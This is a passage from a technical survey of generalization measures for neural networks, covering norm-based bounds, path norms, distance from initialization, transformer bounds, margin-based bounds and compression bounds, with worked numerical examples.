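| Frobenius-to-spectral ratio | Σ ‖W_i‖_F² / ‖W_i‖₂² |
| Squared path norm | sum of the outputs for an all-ones input, with every weight squared |
| Squared distance from initialization | Σ ‖W_i − W_i⁰‖_F² |
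| Fisher–Rao norm | ((d + 1)²/n) · Σ_j (w · ∇ℓ_j)² |

The depth-normalized product corrects for the way a product tends to grow with the number of factors. Ten layers, each with a squared norm of 4, have a product of about a million but a depth-normalized product of 40. The depth-normalized product is also the sum of the squared norms after the layers are rescaled to have equal norms, with their product unchanged. The ratio of the squared Frobenius norm to the squared spectral norm is a rough count of the directions that a layer stretches. It is 1 for a rank-one matrix and equals the number of rows for a square matrix that stretches all directions equally.

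To calculate the path norm, one multiplies the weights along each route from an input to an output, squares each product, adds up the squares, and takes the square root of the sum. If two hidden units have input weights (1, 2) and (3, 0) and output weights 1 and 2, the four routes have products of 1, 2, 6 and 0, so the squared path norm is 1 + 4 + 36 + 0 = 41. A deep network has too many routes to list, since nine hidden layers of 1,000 units give 10^27 routes between each input and output. But a single pass through the network with squared weights and an input of ones gives the same total. In the example, the hidden units output 5 and 9, and the final output is 1 × 5 + 4 × 9 = 41.

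Tengyuan Liang and colleagues proposed the Fisher–Rao norm in 2017. In the formula, ∇ℓ_j is the gradient of the loss on example j. Its inner product with the weights w is the rate at which that loss changes as all the weights grow by the same factor, so the measure depends on the training data as well as the weights.

Convolutional layers and batch normalization, both used in the networks Jiang and colleagues study, complicate the calculations. They compute a convolutional layer's spectral norm for the whole operation on the image, not for the small table of filter weights. Batch normalization rescales a layer's outputs to a standard size, so multiplying that layer's weights by any positive constant leaves the network's function almost unchanged, and the raw norms mean little. Jiang and colleagues therefore fold the normalization into the preceding layer's weights before computing any measure.

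### Which measures survive rescaling

Even without batch normalization, different weights can produce the same function. For example, a network with one input, two hidden ReLU units and one output might have hidden weights (1, 1) and output weights (1, 1). Multiplying the first unit's input weight by 10 and dividing its output weight by 10 changes the hidden weights to (10, 1) and the output weights to (0.1, 1), but the output stays the same for every input. The table shows the effect of this rescaling and of a second one, which multiplies the whole hidden layer by 10 and divides the whole output layer by 10. It takes the original weights as the initialization.

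| Measure | Original | One unit rescaled | Whole layer rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product of squared Frobenius norms | 4 | 102.01 | 4 |
| Product of squared spectral norms | 4 | 102.01 | 4 |
| Depth-normalized product | 4 | 20.2 | 4 |
| Sum of squared weights | 4 | 102.01 | 200.02 |
| Squared distance from initialization | 0 | 81.81 | 163.62 |
| Squared path norm | 2 | 2 | 2 |

Rescaling whole layers does not change the layer products, but rescaling single units can. Neither rescaling changes the path norm, because every path through a unit uses one of its input weights and one of its output weights, and the two changes cancel. The Fisher–Rao norm also stays the same in both cases. Increasing all the weights by 1% has the same effect on the function before and after the rescaling, so the loss changes at the same rate.

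Networks that compute the same function can have different path norms, even though the path norm is invariant to rescaling. Adding two hidden units with input weights of 1 and output weights of 5 and −5 leaves the function unchanged, since their contributions cancel, but raises the squared path norm by 50. Splitting a unit into 100 copies, each with a hundredth of the original output weight, also leaves the function unchanged but divides the unit's contribution to the squared path norm by 100. For this reason, the capacity bound in *Exploring Generalization in Deep Learning* multiplies the squared path norm by the width of each layer. The version of the path norm that adds up absolute values instead of squares does not need this correction.

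Doubling only the output layer's weights changes every layer product and path norm. It also doubles every margin, so researchers usually divide these measures by the squared margin when comparing networks. This matters most for networks trained with cross-entropy, the standard classification loss. Once every training example is classified correctly, larger weights keep reducing this loss, so without the division a norm mainly reflects when training stopped.

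### Random labels and width

In 2017, Neyshabur and colleagues tested four norms: the product of Frobenius norms, the product of spectral norms, and the path norm in its absolute and squared versions. They trained VGG networks, a standard convolutional design, to zero training error on subsets of CIFAR-10 with either true or random labels. Every norm was higher for the networks trained on random labels, as a good complexity measure should be, and the difference grew with the size of the training set.

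A second experiment used networks trained on the same 10,000 correctly labelled images plus a varying number of randomly labelled ones. Each network classified all 10,000 correctly, but both the test error and the norms rose with the number of random labels.

The norms could be used to detect memorized labels, but they could not explain why wider networks generalize better. On MNIST, a two-layer network needed only 32 hidden units to fit the training data, and its test error kept falling as it grew wider. All the norm measures also fell up to 128 units. Beyond that, the absolute path norm and the product of Frobenius norms rose, and the spectral norm rose somewhat beyond 512 units. The squared path norm followed the test error better, but not when multiplied by the widths, as the theory requires.

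The successes on random labels are weaker evidence than they appear. Jiang and colleagues warn that randomizing labels changes the dataset artificially, so the resulting networks may not resemble those people train in practice. Memorizing random labels takes larger changes to the weights, and many quantities could reflect this without tracking the smaller differences between ordinary networks. They also caution against varying only one or two hyperparameters, because a hyperparameter such as width can affect both the measure and the gap even if the two are otherwise unrelated. This second objection weakens the evidence from successes more than from failures, because a general measure should at least get the effect of width right.

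### Distance from initialization

Products of weight norms grow with width partly because of how the weights are initialized. Standard initialization draws each weight at random with a typical size of about 1/√h, where h is the width, to keep signals at a steady size from layer to layer. A hidden weight matrix has h² entries, and their squares average about 1/h, so its Frobenius norm is about √h. Nagarajan and Kolter (2019) prove in *Generalization in Deep Networks* that the product of squared Frobenius norms at initialization grows at least as fast as h^(d−2), up to logarithmic factors. For a five-layer network (d = 5), increasing the width from 100 to 1,000 units therefore multiplies the product by about 1,000.

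An untrained network has almost no generalization gap, because its weights do not depend on the training data. Its random initial weights get further from zero as the network widens, and there is no reason to expect training to bring them back. Nagarajan and Kolter conclude that a norm measured from zero may be useless for explaining generalization. They propose measuring from the initial weights instead, as Dziugaite and Roy had done in their PAC-Bayes bounds.

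The experiments used networks with four hidden layers, trained on MNIST and CIFAR-10 at a range of widths. In one MNIST experiment, training continued until at least 99% of the images had a margin of 10 or more, which keeps the scale of the outputs roughly comparable. As width increased, the distance from initialization mostly stayed constant or fell, with a slight logarithmic rise in some of the widest networks, and the generalization error also stayed constant or fell. The distance increased with the share of corrupted labels, so this measure also distinguishes true labels from random ones. In several experiments, including those with noisy labels, training stopped at about 10% of the initial loss, so not all of the networks had interpolated the data. The distance also grew with the number of training examples, whereas a measure of the generalization gap should shrink as examples are added.

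The theory is less complete than the experiments. For networks without ReLUs, which can only compute linear functions, Nagarajan and Kolter prove a limit on the complexity that does not depend on width. If the weights are within a distance r of their initial values, it scales as

d · c^d · (r + 1)^d · B / √n,

where c is a constant up to logarithmic factors. The limit is still exponential in depth, and for r = 5 and five layers, (r + 1)^d is already 7,776. They had no such result for ReLU networks. Using the distance from initialization in an existing PAC-Bayes bound tightens it by a factor of about √h, but a dependence on width remains.

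They also show that a limit on the distance from initialization implies a limit on the product of spectral norms. By the triangle inequality, a layer's spectral norm is at most its initial spectral norm, which is roughly constant, plus the distance its weights have moved. The reverse does not hold, so the distance contains information that the spectral product lacks.

### A measure that falls with width

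Neyshabur, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Understanding the Role of Over-Parametrization in Generalization of Neural Networks*, turned the distance from initialization into a bound for two-layer ReLU networks. Earlier proofs had split the network into layers. They split it into hidden units and gave each unit two numbers. Its capacity β is the distance that its vector of input weights moved during training, and its impact α is the length of its vector of output weights. Leaving aside a term for the initial weights, their limit on the complexity is proportional to

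(α₁β₁ + α₂β₂ + … + α_hβ_h) / γ,

where γ is the margin.

Adding hidden units adds terms to this sum, so it can fall only if the terms shrink fast enough. In two-layer networks trained on CIFAR-10, capacity and impact each shrank faster than 1/√h, so their product shrank faster than 1/h and the sum fell. If both shrank as h^(−0.6), for example, widening the network from 64 to 4,096 units would cut the sum by more than half. Experiments on MNIST and SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, gave similar results.

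Measurements of the hidden layer show why earlier norms failed. As width increased, the layer's Frobenius norm first fell and then rose, while its distance from initialization kept falling. The trained weight vectors were almost at right angles to their initial values in small networks, but pointed in almost the same direction in large ones. Neyshabur, Li and colleagues explain this by noting that the random hidden units of an infinitely wide network already include every possible feature, so training only has to select among them by setting the output weights. A wider network is closer to this limit, so its hidden weights need to move less.

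They compared their bound with earlier ones on the same networks and found that the earlier bounds increased with width. Liang and colleagues' Fisher–Rao norm had also tracked generalization in larger networks, but its capacity bound applied only to linear networks.

However, the new bound has an extra term that grows with width, which works against the explanation. The proof adds this term, about √(h/n), so that the result holds for networks whose capacities and impacts are not known in advance. With 50,000 examples, it is 0.04 for 64 units but 0.40 for 8,192. The authors argue that the term is small compared with the rest of the bound in the cases that matter, and that it may be an artifact of the proof. They also give a version that avoids it for large h but has a weaker main term. Still, a term that reaches 0.40 before any constants leaves little room for a useful guarantee. The result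 is better evidence that the measure correctly orders two-layer networks by width than that it limits their error. It also does not cover the effect of depth.

### Shortcut connections and transformers

Most of these bounds were designed for plain chains of layers. The path norm is easier to extend to other architectures because its definition requires only a set of routes from inputs to outputs. In 2015 Neyshabur and colleagues gave a bound based on the absolute path norm for any network without loops, including networks with connections that skip layers. That bound includes a factor of 2 for each layer. In 2023 Antoine Gonon and colleagues extended path norms to a broad class of ReLU networks with biases, shortcut connections and max-pooling.

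Transformers, the architecture behind current language models, need a different analysis. A transformer represents a text as a list of tokens (words or parts of words), each with a vector of N numbers. In each layer, an attention step replaces each token's vector with a weighted average of all the tokens' vectors. One matrix determines the averaging weights, a second transforms the vectors being averaged, and a feedforward step then applies a third matrix to each token's vector separately.

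Sakai and Imaizumi (2026), in *Spectrum-Adaptive Generalization Bounds for Trained Deep Transformers*, review the norm bounds for transformers. In 2022 Benjamin Edelman and colleagues proved a bound that depends only logarithmically on the length of the text and has no explicit polynomial dependence on N. In 2024 Trauger and Tewari removed the dependence on text length. Both bounds retain the Lipschitz product as a factor of C^L, where L is the number of layers and C reflects how much each layer can stretch differences between inputs. If C is 2, twelve layers contribute a factor of 4,096.

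The bounds also depend on N through their norms. Edelman and colleagues' bound uses the sum of the lengths of a matrix's columns, and Trauger and Tewari's uses the sum of the absolute values of all its entries. For an N × N matrix with N = 768 whose entries all have size 1/√N, these sums are 768 and about 21,000.

*Sharper Generalization Bounds for Transformer* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) bounds the excess risk instead of the generalization gap. Excess risk is how much worse the trained model does on new data than the best model in its class. The bounds use the ranks and norms of the weight matrices and converge at the optimal rate, up to constant factors. Sakai and Imaizumi describe this rate as 1/n, compared with 1/√n for the usual bounds on the gap.

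Sakai and Imaizumi's own bound lets the choice of norm depend on the trained weights. It uses the sum of a matrix's singular values, each raised to a power p between 0 and 2. Singular values are the factors by which the matrix stretches a set of perpendicular directions. At p = 2 the sum is the squared Frobenius norm, and at p = 0 it is the rank, the number of singular values that are not zero. The matrix with rows (3, 0) and (4, 5) has singular values of 6.71 and 2.24, so the sum is 2 at p = 0, 8.9 at p = 1 and 50 at p = 2. The bound holds for all values of p at once, so one can choose the best p for each matrix after training. Ledent and colleagues had introduced this approach for fully connected and convolutional networks in 2025.

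A lower p reduces the effect of depth. At p = 0 the factor of C^L disappears, and for matrices of rank r the bound on the gap scales as

√(L·r·N / n),

up to constants and logarithms. A matrix of rank r with N rows and N columns has about 2rN free parameters, so L·r·N is essentially a parameter count that gives credit for low rank. At full rank it becomes L·N², which is a third of the number of weights in the attention and feedforward matrices of their simplified transformer.

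Sakai and Imaizumi compared the leading term of their bound with that of Edelman and colleagues' bound on BERT Miniatures, a set of small language models with published weights. Their term grew more slowly with both depth and N. But the best choice was p = 0 for every matrix in every model, so on these transformers the most flexible of the norm bounds reduces to counting parameters. This is partly because BERT's design limits many of its attention matrices to rank 64. In the feedforward matrices, a higher p would have made the bound depend too strongly on depth and N.

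The comparison covers only how the terms grow, and Sakai and Imaizumi expect the full bounds to be vacuous for these models. At full rank with 12 layers and N = 768, L·N² is about 7 million, so with fewer training examples than that, the square root would exceed 1 even without constants. Their theory also leaves out shortcut connections, multiple attention heads and the usual normalization layers. The published models come without training losses, so Sakai and Imaizumi could not check whether the terms follow the generalization gap.

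## Margins and normalized margins

A norm bound limits how much a network's scores can vary, but the network makes a mistake only when a wrong class gets the highest score. The margin, which is the correct class's score minus the highest wrong class's score, measures how far the network is from such a mistake. If moving from one cat picture to another changes no score by more than 1, the margin falls by at most 2. The network is then sure to classify the second picture correctly if its margin on the first was 3, but not if it was 1.5.

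### Linear classifiers

The theory is simplest for linear classifiers with two classes, labelled +1 and −1. The classifier predicts the sign of w·x, where w has length 1. The margin of an example with label y is y(w·x), which is its distance from the boundary, with a minus sign if the example is on the wrong side. The support vector machine, a standard method since the 1990s, chooses the boundary with the largest distance to the nearest training example.

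Suppose that all inputs have length at most 1 and that each of the n training examples has a margin of at least γ. Larsen and Schalburg (2025), in *Tight Generalization Bounds for Large-Margin Halfspaces*, prove that with probability at least 1 − δ the error on new data is then at most

c · (ln(eγ²n)/(γ²n) + ln(e/δ)/n),

where c is a constant. If the inputs have length up to R, γ/R replaces γ, so what matters is the margin relative to the radius of the data. As in the norm limit for linear predictors, the number of dimensions does not appear. With 50,000 examples and a margin of 0.1, the first term is about 1.4% before the constant. With a margin of 0.01, it is about 52%.

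Bartlett and Shawe-Taylor proved the first bound of this kind in 1999. Only the constant in the 2025 version can be improved, because Grønlund and colleagues showed in 2020 that some data distributions produce errors this large.

The dimension drops out because a large margin leaves room for rounding. The proof projects the inputs and w onto k random directions, then rounds w to a point on a grid. Both steps change w·x slightly, but if k is about 1/γ², times a logarithmic factor, the change is less than γ/2 for nearly every example, so those examples stay on the same side of the boundary. The grid has only about e^(ck) points, so the infinite class of linear classifiers behaves like a finite class of M classifiers, with ln M roughly proportional to 1/γ².

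One odd example can have a tiny margin even if the classifier separates all the others widely. Some bounds handle this by letting a few examples fall below γ and adding their share to the limit on the error. Wei and Ma (2019), in *Improved Sample Complexities for Deep Networks and Robust Classification*, use a bound that averages over the examples instead. For inputs of length 1 and a classifier that fits the training data perfectly, it limits the error to about

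(1/n) · √(Σ (‖w‖/γ_i)²),

where γ_i is the margin of example i. Take ‖w‖ = 1 and 50,000 examples, of which one has a margin of 0.001 and the rest have margins of 0.2. The textbook bound uses only the smallest margin and gives 1/(0.001·√50,000), or about 4.5. The averaged bound gives 0.03.

### Why a network's margin needs normalizing

Fixing the length of w sets the scale of a linear classifier's margins, but a network's scores have no natural scale. Multiplying the last weight matrix by 10 makes every margin ten times larger without changing any predictions.

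*Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021) points out that a bound using the raw margin would be invalid. Suppose a theorem limited the error to a constant divided by the margin γ. If we took a network that had memorized random labels and was wrong on 90% of new images, and multiplied its last layer by a million, the limit would shrink to almost zero but the error would stay at 90%. A valid bound has to divide the margin by something that grows with the scores.

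### The spectrally normalized bound

In *Spectrally-normalized margin bounds for neural networks*, Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky (2017) divide the margin by a quantity they call the spectral complexity. For a ReLU network with weight matrices W₁ to W_d, it is

R = (‖W₁‖₂ · … · ‖W_d‖₂) · (Σ (‖W_i − M_i‖₂,₁ / ‖W_i‖₂)^(2/3))^(3/2).

Their theorem states that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every network and every γ > 0 satisfy

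error on new data ≤ (share of training examples with margin at most γ) + C · (‖X‖·R·ln(h)/(γn) + √(ln(1/δ)/n)).

Here h is the largest layer width, counting the input as a layer, and C stands for constants and further logarithmic factors.

The first factor of R is the product of spectral norms, which limits how much the network can stretch the difference between two inputs. The second is a correction that adds up over the layers. The norm ‖·‖₂,₁ is the sum of the lengths of a matrix's rows, each of which holds the input weights of one unit. For the matrix with rows (3, 0) and (4, 5), that sum is 3 + 6.40 = 9.40. Dividing it by the matrix's spectral norm, 6.71, gives a ratio of 1.40. If all d layers have the same ratio, the correction is d^(3/2) times that ratio.

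M_i is a reference matrix chosen before training. Bartlett and colleagues set it to zero for AlexNet and suggest the identity matrix for ResNets. The initial weights would also be valid, and the correction would then depend on how far each layer's weights move during training.

‖X‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared lengths of the training inputs. If all n inputs have length B, then ‖X‖/n equals B/√n.

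The form of R comes from the proof, which replaces each weight matrix with one from a finite list, chosen so that the layer's outputs on the training data barely change. Later layers can magnify the resulting error by their spectral norms, so R contains the product of those norms. The sum, with its unusual exponents, comes from dividing the total permitted error optimally among the layers. A larger margin permits a larger total error, so the list can be shorter.

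The bounds of Golowich and colleagues multiply Frobenius norms across layers. This bound multiplies only the smaller spectral norms, and width and depth affect it only through the norms and logarithms. For example, a network might have five layers of 1,000 units, with every row of length 1, every spectral norm equal to 2, and M_i = 0. The row lengths add up to 1,000 per layer, so each layer's ratio is 500 and the correction is about 5,600. The product of the spectral norms is 32, which makes R about 179,000. With 50,000 inputs of length 1, the main term is about 800/γ before any logarithms, so the bound is vacuous unless the margins are above 800.

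### The same bound through PAC-Bayes

In *A PAC-Bayesian Approach to Spectrally-Normalized Margin Bounds for Neural Networks*, Neyshabur, Bhojanapalli and Srebro (2017) reached a similar result by adding noise to the weights.

1. PAC-Bayes bounds apply to a randomized classifier. But if, with probability at least 1/2, the noise changes every score by less than γ/4 on every possible input, the bound carries over to the trained network itself. The price is that a training example with a margin of γ or less counts as a mistake.
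2. Let U_i be the noise in layer i, with a spectral norm of at most ‖W_i‖₂/d. The output then changes by at most e·B times the product of the layers' spectral norms, times the sum of the ratios ‖U_i‖₂/‖W_i‖₂.
3. This sets the largest noise level σ that the margin can tolerate, which is proportional to γ.
4. The Kullback–Leibler divergence is at most the sum of the squared weights divided by 2σ², so more noise gives a smaller divergence.

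Combining these steps gives a main term, up to logarithms, of

(B/(γ√n)) · ‖W₁‖₂ · … · ‖W_d‖₂ · d√h · √(Σ ‖W_i‖_F²/‖W_i‖₂²).

In the five-layer example, this is again about 800/γ. Bartlett and colleagues show that it never improves on their own bound, apart from logarithmic factors, and Neyshabur and colleagues agree that the revised 2017 bound is strictly better. Still, the derivation connects margins to sharpness by showing that a network with large margins relative to its norms can tolerate more noise without changing its answers.

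Neyshabur, Bhojanapalli and Srebro also compared their bound with one based on VC dimension. Even in the best case, where B times the product of spectral norms is about as small as the margin, their bound is tighter only if each layer's Frobenius norm is well below √(h/d) times its spectral norm. For a network with d = 10 layers of h = 1,000 units, √(h/d) is 10, while the ratio of the two norms can be as high as 31.6. Each layer's weights would have to act mainly in fewer than about 100 of 1,000 directions.

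### Margins for true and random labels

As with other vacuous bounds, the normalized margin might still rank networks or tasks correctly. Bartlett and colleagues trained AlexNet by plain stochastic gradient descent without regularization and plotted the distribution of margins over the training set. On CIFAR-10, the raw margins looked similar for true and random labels, but after division by R·‖X‖/n, those for random labels were clearly smaller.

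The normalized margins also reflected the difficulty of different datasets. Those for MNIST were all far larger than those for CIFAR-10. When Bartlett and colleagues randomized the MNIST labels, the margins fell slightly below those for CIFAR-10 with random labels. By this measure, CIFAR-100 with its true labels was about as hard as CIFAR-10 with random ones. They consider this consistent with the high test error on CIFAR-100, but it is also a warning sign, because a network trained on CIFAR-100 generalizes to new images to some extent, while one trained on random labels does not.

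Normalization also helped within a single training run. The product of spectral norms kept growing after the generalization gap had levelled off, but the normalized margins stabilized. Weight decay had no visible effect on the normalized margins.

These comparisons are mostly between tasks rather than between networks trained on the same task, and random labels are an extreme case. Mouton (2024), in *On margin-based generalization prediction in deep neural networks*, trained networks of various sizes on MNIST and CIFAR-10 after corrupting either some of the labels or some of the images. The two kinds of corruption had very different effects on the margins, measured as distances in image space. A small average margin is therefore not a direct measure of how much noise a network has memorized.

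A few studies have applied margins to quantum machine learning, where a quantum circuit does the classifying. *Understanding Generalization in Quantum Machine Learning with Margins* (2024) argues for using margins instead of parameter counts. The thesis *When Quantum Meets AI* (2026) reports experiments that varied the number of layers, the circuit design and the share of random labels. In these experiments, the inverse of the median margin followed the generalization gap more closely than an effective parameter count did. *Margin-Based Generalization for Quantum Machine Learning with Classical Data Encoding* (Ryu, Hur and Park, 2026) shows that the existing margin bound applies unchanged when the method of encoding ordinary data into quantum states is fixed.

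Bartlett and colleagues left open why stochastic gradient descent finds large margins. Lyu and Li gave a partial answer in 2019. They showed that gradient descent steadily increases a smoothed version of the normalized margin in networks whose output scales as a fixed power of the weights, including plain ReLU networks without bias terms. According to Wei and Ma, however, the result establishes convergence only to a stationary point of the margin-maximization problem, which may not be the maximum.

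### Predicting the gap from a distribution of margins

The 2017 bound holds for every γ at once, so it depends on the whole distribution of margins. Suppose the complexity term is 2%/γ, and that 1% of the training examples have margins below 0.05, 5% below 0.2 and 30% below 0.5. The bound is then 41% at γ = 0.05, 15% at 0.2 and 34% at 0.5. The lowest of these comes from setting γ above the margins of the worst 5% of examples, which isn't possible with a measure that uses only the smallest margin.

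*Distribution of Classification Margins* (2021) tests one summary of the margin distribution, the area under the curve of sorted normalized margins. Among 100 convolutional networks trained on two classes of CIFAR images, this area predicted which networks had lower test error. The networks differed only in the scale of their initial weights, so the result is only weak evidence that the area predicts test error when other hyperparameters vary.

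A broader study, *Predicting the Generalization Gap in Deep Networks with Margin Distributions* (Jiang, Krishnan and colleagues, 2018), uses margins inside the network as well as at the output. The authors treat the activations at a given layer as the input to the rest of the network, and ask how far those activations would have to move to produce a tie between the correct class i and its strongest rival j. The exact distance is intractable, so they approximate it by

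(f_i − f_j) / ‖∇f_i − ∇f_j‖,

where f_i and f_j are the two scores and the gradients are with respect to the activations. If the scores are 7 and 4, and their difference changes by at most 1.5 per unit of movement, the distance is about 2.

Multiplying the last layer by 10 multiplies both the numerator and the denominator of the distance by 10, so the distance does not change. But scaling a hidden layer up and the next one down changes distances measured in the activations between them. To correct for this, Jiang, Krishnan and colleagues divide the distance by the spread of those activations, which is the square root of their total variance over the training set.

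Five numbers summarize the distances at each layer: the median, the two quartiles and two values that mark the ends of the normal range. Four layers, including the input, give 20 numbers per network. A linear regression on the logarithms of these numbers predicts the generalization gap. Misclassified examples are left out because their distances are negative and so have no logarithm.

The study used three pools of networks. The first contained 216 nine-layer convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10, with generalization gaps of 1 to 35 percentage points. They differed in width, dropout, weight decay, batch normalization and data augmentation, and some had 20% of their training labels corrupted. The other two pools contained 32-layer ResNets, 216 for CIFAR-10 and 324 for CIFAR-100. The regressions explained 94%, 87% and 97% of the variance in the gap respectively, adjusted for the number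 of inputs. Five numbers summarizing the 2017 normalized output margins explained 73% in the first pool. Jiang, Krishnan and colleagues did not compute those margins for the ResNets, because the shortcut connections make it unclear how to apply the bound.

The next table gives the share of variance explained in networks held out from the regression. A negative value means the regression did worse than predicting the average gap for every network.

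| Statistics used | Convolutional, CIFAR-10 | ResNet, CIFAR-10 | ResNet, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 20, normalized | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.96 |
| All 20, without dividing by spread | 0.86 | 0.74 | 0.94 |
| All 20, without logarithms | 0.84 | 0.66 | 0.87 |
| Five from the best single layer | 0.84 | 0.33 | 0.94 |
| Five from the 2017 output margins | 0.70 | not computed | not computed |
| Earlier gradient-based input margin | negative | negative | negative |

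Five numbers from one well-chosen layer reach 0.84 in the first pool, so the advantage over the 2017 margins doesn't come only from having more numbers. But Jiang, Krishnan and colleagues acknowledge that the 2017 theorem gives an upper limit and was not meant as an estimate.

A more serious limitation is that fitting the regression's coefficients requires training many other networks and measuring their gaps on test data. The resulting predictor is calibrated to a pool of similar networks, and no theory determines what the coefficients should be. *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them* also criticizes the study because the networks in a pool all have the same depth and because their training errors can differ greatly. To get small gaps, the study trained some networks with heavy weight decay, which lowered their training accuracy. Among the CIFAR-100 networks, test accuracy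 ranged from 12% to 73%. The margins may therefore have helped the regression partly because they reflect how well each network fit its training data, which the training error measures directly.

It is also unclear which layers' margins matter. *Maximize margins for robust splicing detection* (2025) studies networks that detect doctored photographs, tested across 20 domains. Margins at the first and last layers correlated clearly with the generalization gap, but margins at the layers in between did not. These gaps include the effects of different image processing, so they are not directly comparable with gaps measured when training and test data come from the same source.

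A plausible explanation for the poor results with input margins is that the nearest boundary often lies in a direction in which natural images hardly vary, so the distance to it reveals little about new images. *Input margins can predict generalization too* (2023) measures the distance only along the directions in which the training images vary most, which made the margins more predictive on tasks from a 2020 competition.

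The ratio of margin to gradient also appears in *Neural Expansion* (2026), which defines a "generalization interval", a version of the margin along a chosen direction away from an example. If the network is approximately linear near the example, this interval is at least about as long as the margin divided by the total rate at which the scores change in that direction. The theorem applies to one example at a time and does not by itself bound the error on new data.

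### The all-layer margin

Wei and Ma designed a margin that gives deep networks a bound almost as simple as the linear one. They disturb every layer at once, multiplying layer i's disturbance δ_i by the length of the previous layer's output so that disturbances at different layers are comparable. The all-layer margin m is the smallest total size of the disturbances, √(Σ‖δ_i‖²), that makes the network misclassify the example. In a linear classifier with inputs of length 1, m equals the ordinary margin.

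Suppose a network has two layers that multiply their inputs by 2 and 3 respectively, and the sign of the result is its prediction. An input of 1 gives an output of 6, so the output margin is 6. A disturbance of −2 at the first layer brings the output to zero, while a disturbance at the second layer alone would have to be −3, so the all-layer margin is 2. Multiplying the second layer's weight by 10 raises the output margin to 60 but leaves the all-layer margin at 2.

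For networks with no training errors, Wei and Ma prove that the error on new data is at most about

((C₁ + C₂ + … + C_k)/√n) · √(average of 1/m² over the training set),

up to logarithmic factors and smaller terms. C_i measures the complexity of layer i, typically through a norm of its weights. The complexities add up instead of multiplying because replacing one layer with a slightly different one has the same effect as a disturbance at that layer. The replacement can therefore change m by no more than the difference between the two layers, however much the later layers amplify it.

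Amplification still affects the bound through m. If later layers magnify disturbances strongly, a small one is enough to cause a mistake, so m is small. To a first approximation, m is at least the output margin divided by a quantity that combines, across layers, the length of each layer's input and how strongly the output responds to a change in that layer. Both describe the network's behavior on the example itself, whereas the product of spectral norms reflects the worst possible amplification at every layer. The new bound therefore avoids exponential growth with depth only when the trained network is well behaved on its training data, which Wei and Ma say is the case in practice.

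Computing m exactly is probably too hard, but Wei and Ma designed a training method based on it. At each step, the method disturbs the hidden layers in the direction that increases the loss, then adjusts the weights to reduce the loss under that disturbance. With a wide ResNet on CIFAR-10, the error on held-out images fell from 4.15% to 3.42%. Without data augmentation it fell from 9.59% to 6.74%, and with 20% random labels from 9.43% to 6.72%. Each figure is the best error reached during a single run, so the smaller improvements are less certain. The results are stronger evidence for the training method than for m as a predictor.

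### Setting the margin during training

Correlations like these do not show whether larger normalized margins cause better generalization. Farhang, Bernstein and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Investigating Generalization by Controlling Normalized Margin* by setting the margin directly. They rescaled every input to a fixed length and, after each training step, every weight matrix to a fixed Frobenius norm. They trained with a squared loss between the network's output for each example and α times its label. If this loss reaches zero, every training example has a margin of exactly α, and the scale of the weights is known.

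The first experiment reproduced the 2017 result with two networks trained on 1,000 MNIST digits. The network trained on true labels had larger spectrally normalized margins and a test accuracy of 81%, against 8.3% for the one trained on random labels. The second experiment fixed the weight norms and set α to 100 for the random labels and 1 for the true ones. The network trained on random labels then had the larger margins, but its test accuracy was only 10%, against 81% for the other.

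The theorem gives only an upper limit on error, so the reversal is consistent with it. But the reversal means that no bound of this form can be useful for the network with true labels, however small the constants. The network with random labels is wrong on about 90% of new digits, so any valid bound computed from its normalized margins must be at least about 90%. The network with true labels has smaller normalized margins and the same number of examples, so the same formula gives it a bound at least as high, although its actual error is 19%.

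A second experiment compared pairs of networks trained on the same 500 correctly labelled digits with the same target margin. One network in each pair was also trained on 1,000 randomly labelled digits. The two networks had very similar Frobenius-normalized margins on the 500 shared digits, but test accuracy was 81% for the network trained only on correct labels and 35% for the other.

In another set of pairs, Farhang and colleagues changed only how they found the weights, to avoid the objection that nobody trains networks on deliberately wrong labels. They drew random weights until a network classified five images of digits correctly, then trained a second network by gradient descent to give the same outputs on those images. At some widths, the two kinds of network differed significantly in average test accuracy, despite nearly identical normalized margins. Five training examples are very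 few, but random search would hardly succeed with more.

The normalized margin did predict test accuracy in more ordinary training. Farhang and colleagues trained two-layer networks on 1,000 correctly labelled MNIST digits and varied the scale of the initial weights, the target margin, or the normalized margin directly. Accuracy rose with the normalized margin in all three cases, and the three curves of accuracy against normalized margin nearly coincided. This may also explain why the area under the margin curve predicted generalization so well for the 100 convolutional networks that differed only in the scale of their initial weights.

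Farhang and colleagues explain both sets of results with a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions that describes very wide networks with random weights. Among the functions that fit the training labels with margin γ, the prediction for a new input has an average proportional to γ and a random variation that does not depend on γ. For a fixed weight scale, the prediction is therefore mostly random when the margin is small. A large margin makes the average dominate, but the average can still be wrong, so a network trained on random labels generalizes poorly even with a large margin.

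If this explanation is right and small margins hurt only by adding noise, averaging the outputs of many small-margin networks should cancel the noise and improve accuracy. Margin bounds do not predict this improvement. When networks classified digits as even or odd, such averages reached the test accuracy of single networks with large margins.

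## Size after pruning or compression

If a network has large margins, small changes to its weights leave its predictions on the training data unchanged. Deleting some weights and rounding others should then give a nearly equivalent network that can be stored in fewer bits. That number of bits is a complexity measure, and it can be low even for a network with millions of weights.

### From bits to a bound

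A string of b bits has 2^b possible values, so it can describe at most 2^b different networks. Substituting M = 2^b into the limit for a finite class, √(ln(M/δ)/(2n)), gives

√((b·ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / (2n)).

With 50,000 training examples and δ = 0.05, the limit on the gap is about 8 percentage points for a network of 1,000 bits and 24 points for one of 8,000 bits. The limit reaches 100 points at about 144,000 bits, or 18 kilobytes.

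A sharper limit holds for networks that make no training errors. A network with true error R classifies n fresh examples correctly with probability (1 − R)^n. If there are 2^b networks, the chance that any with an error of at least R does so is at most 2^b·(1 − R)^n. Setting this equal to δ and solving for R gives

R = 1 − 2^(−(b + log₂(1/δ))/n).

For 8,000 bits, this is 10.5%. In a balanced ten-class problem, guessing has an error of 90%, and R is below 90% only if b is less than about 3.3 bits per training example. Storing the training labels also takes about 3.3 bits per example (log₂ 10), so the bound beats guessing only if the network can be described in fewer bits than the labels it reproduces.

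The length b can differ between networks. If the code is fixed before training and no codeword is the beginning of another, the values 2^(−length) add up to at most one. They can serve as the prior weights P(h) in the bound that Wilson cites, with ln(1/P(h)) equal to the length times ln 2. Marking where a description ends adds roughly 2·log₂ b bits, or 26 for an 8,000-bit network. The code can also refer to anything chosen before training, such as the architecture and the random initial weights, so the description only has to record what training changed.

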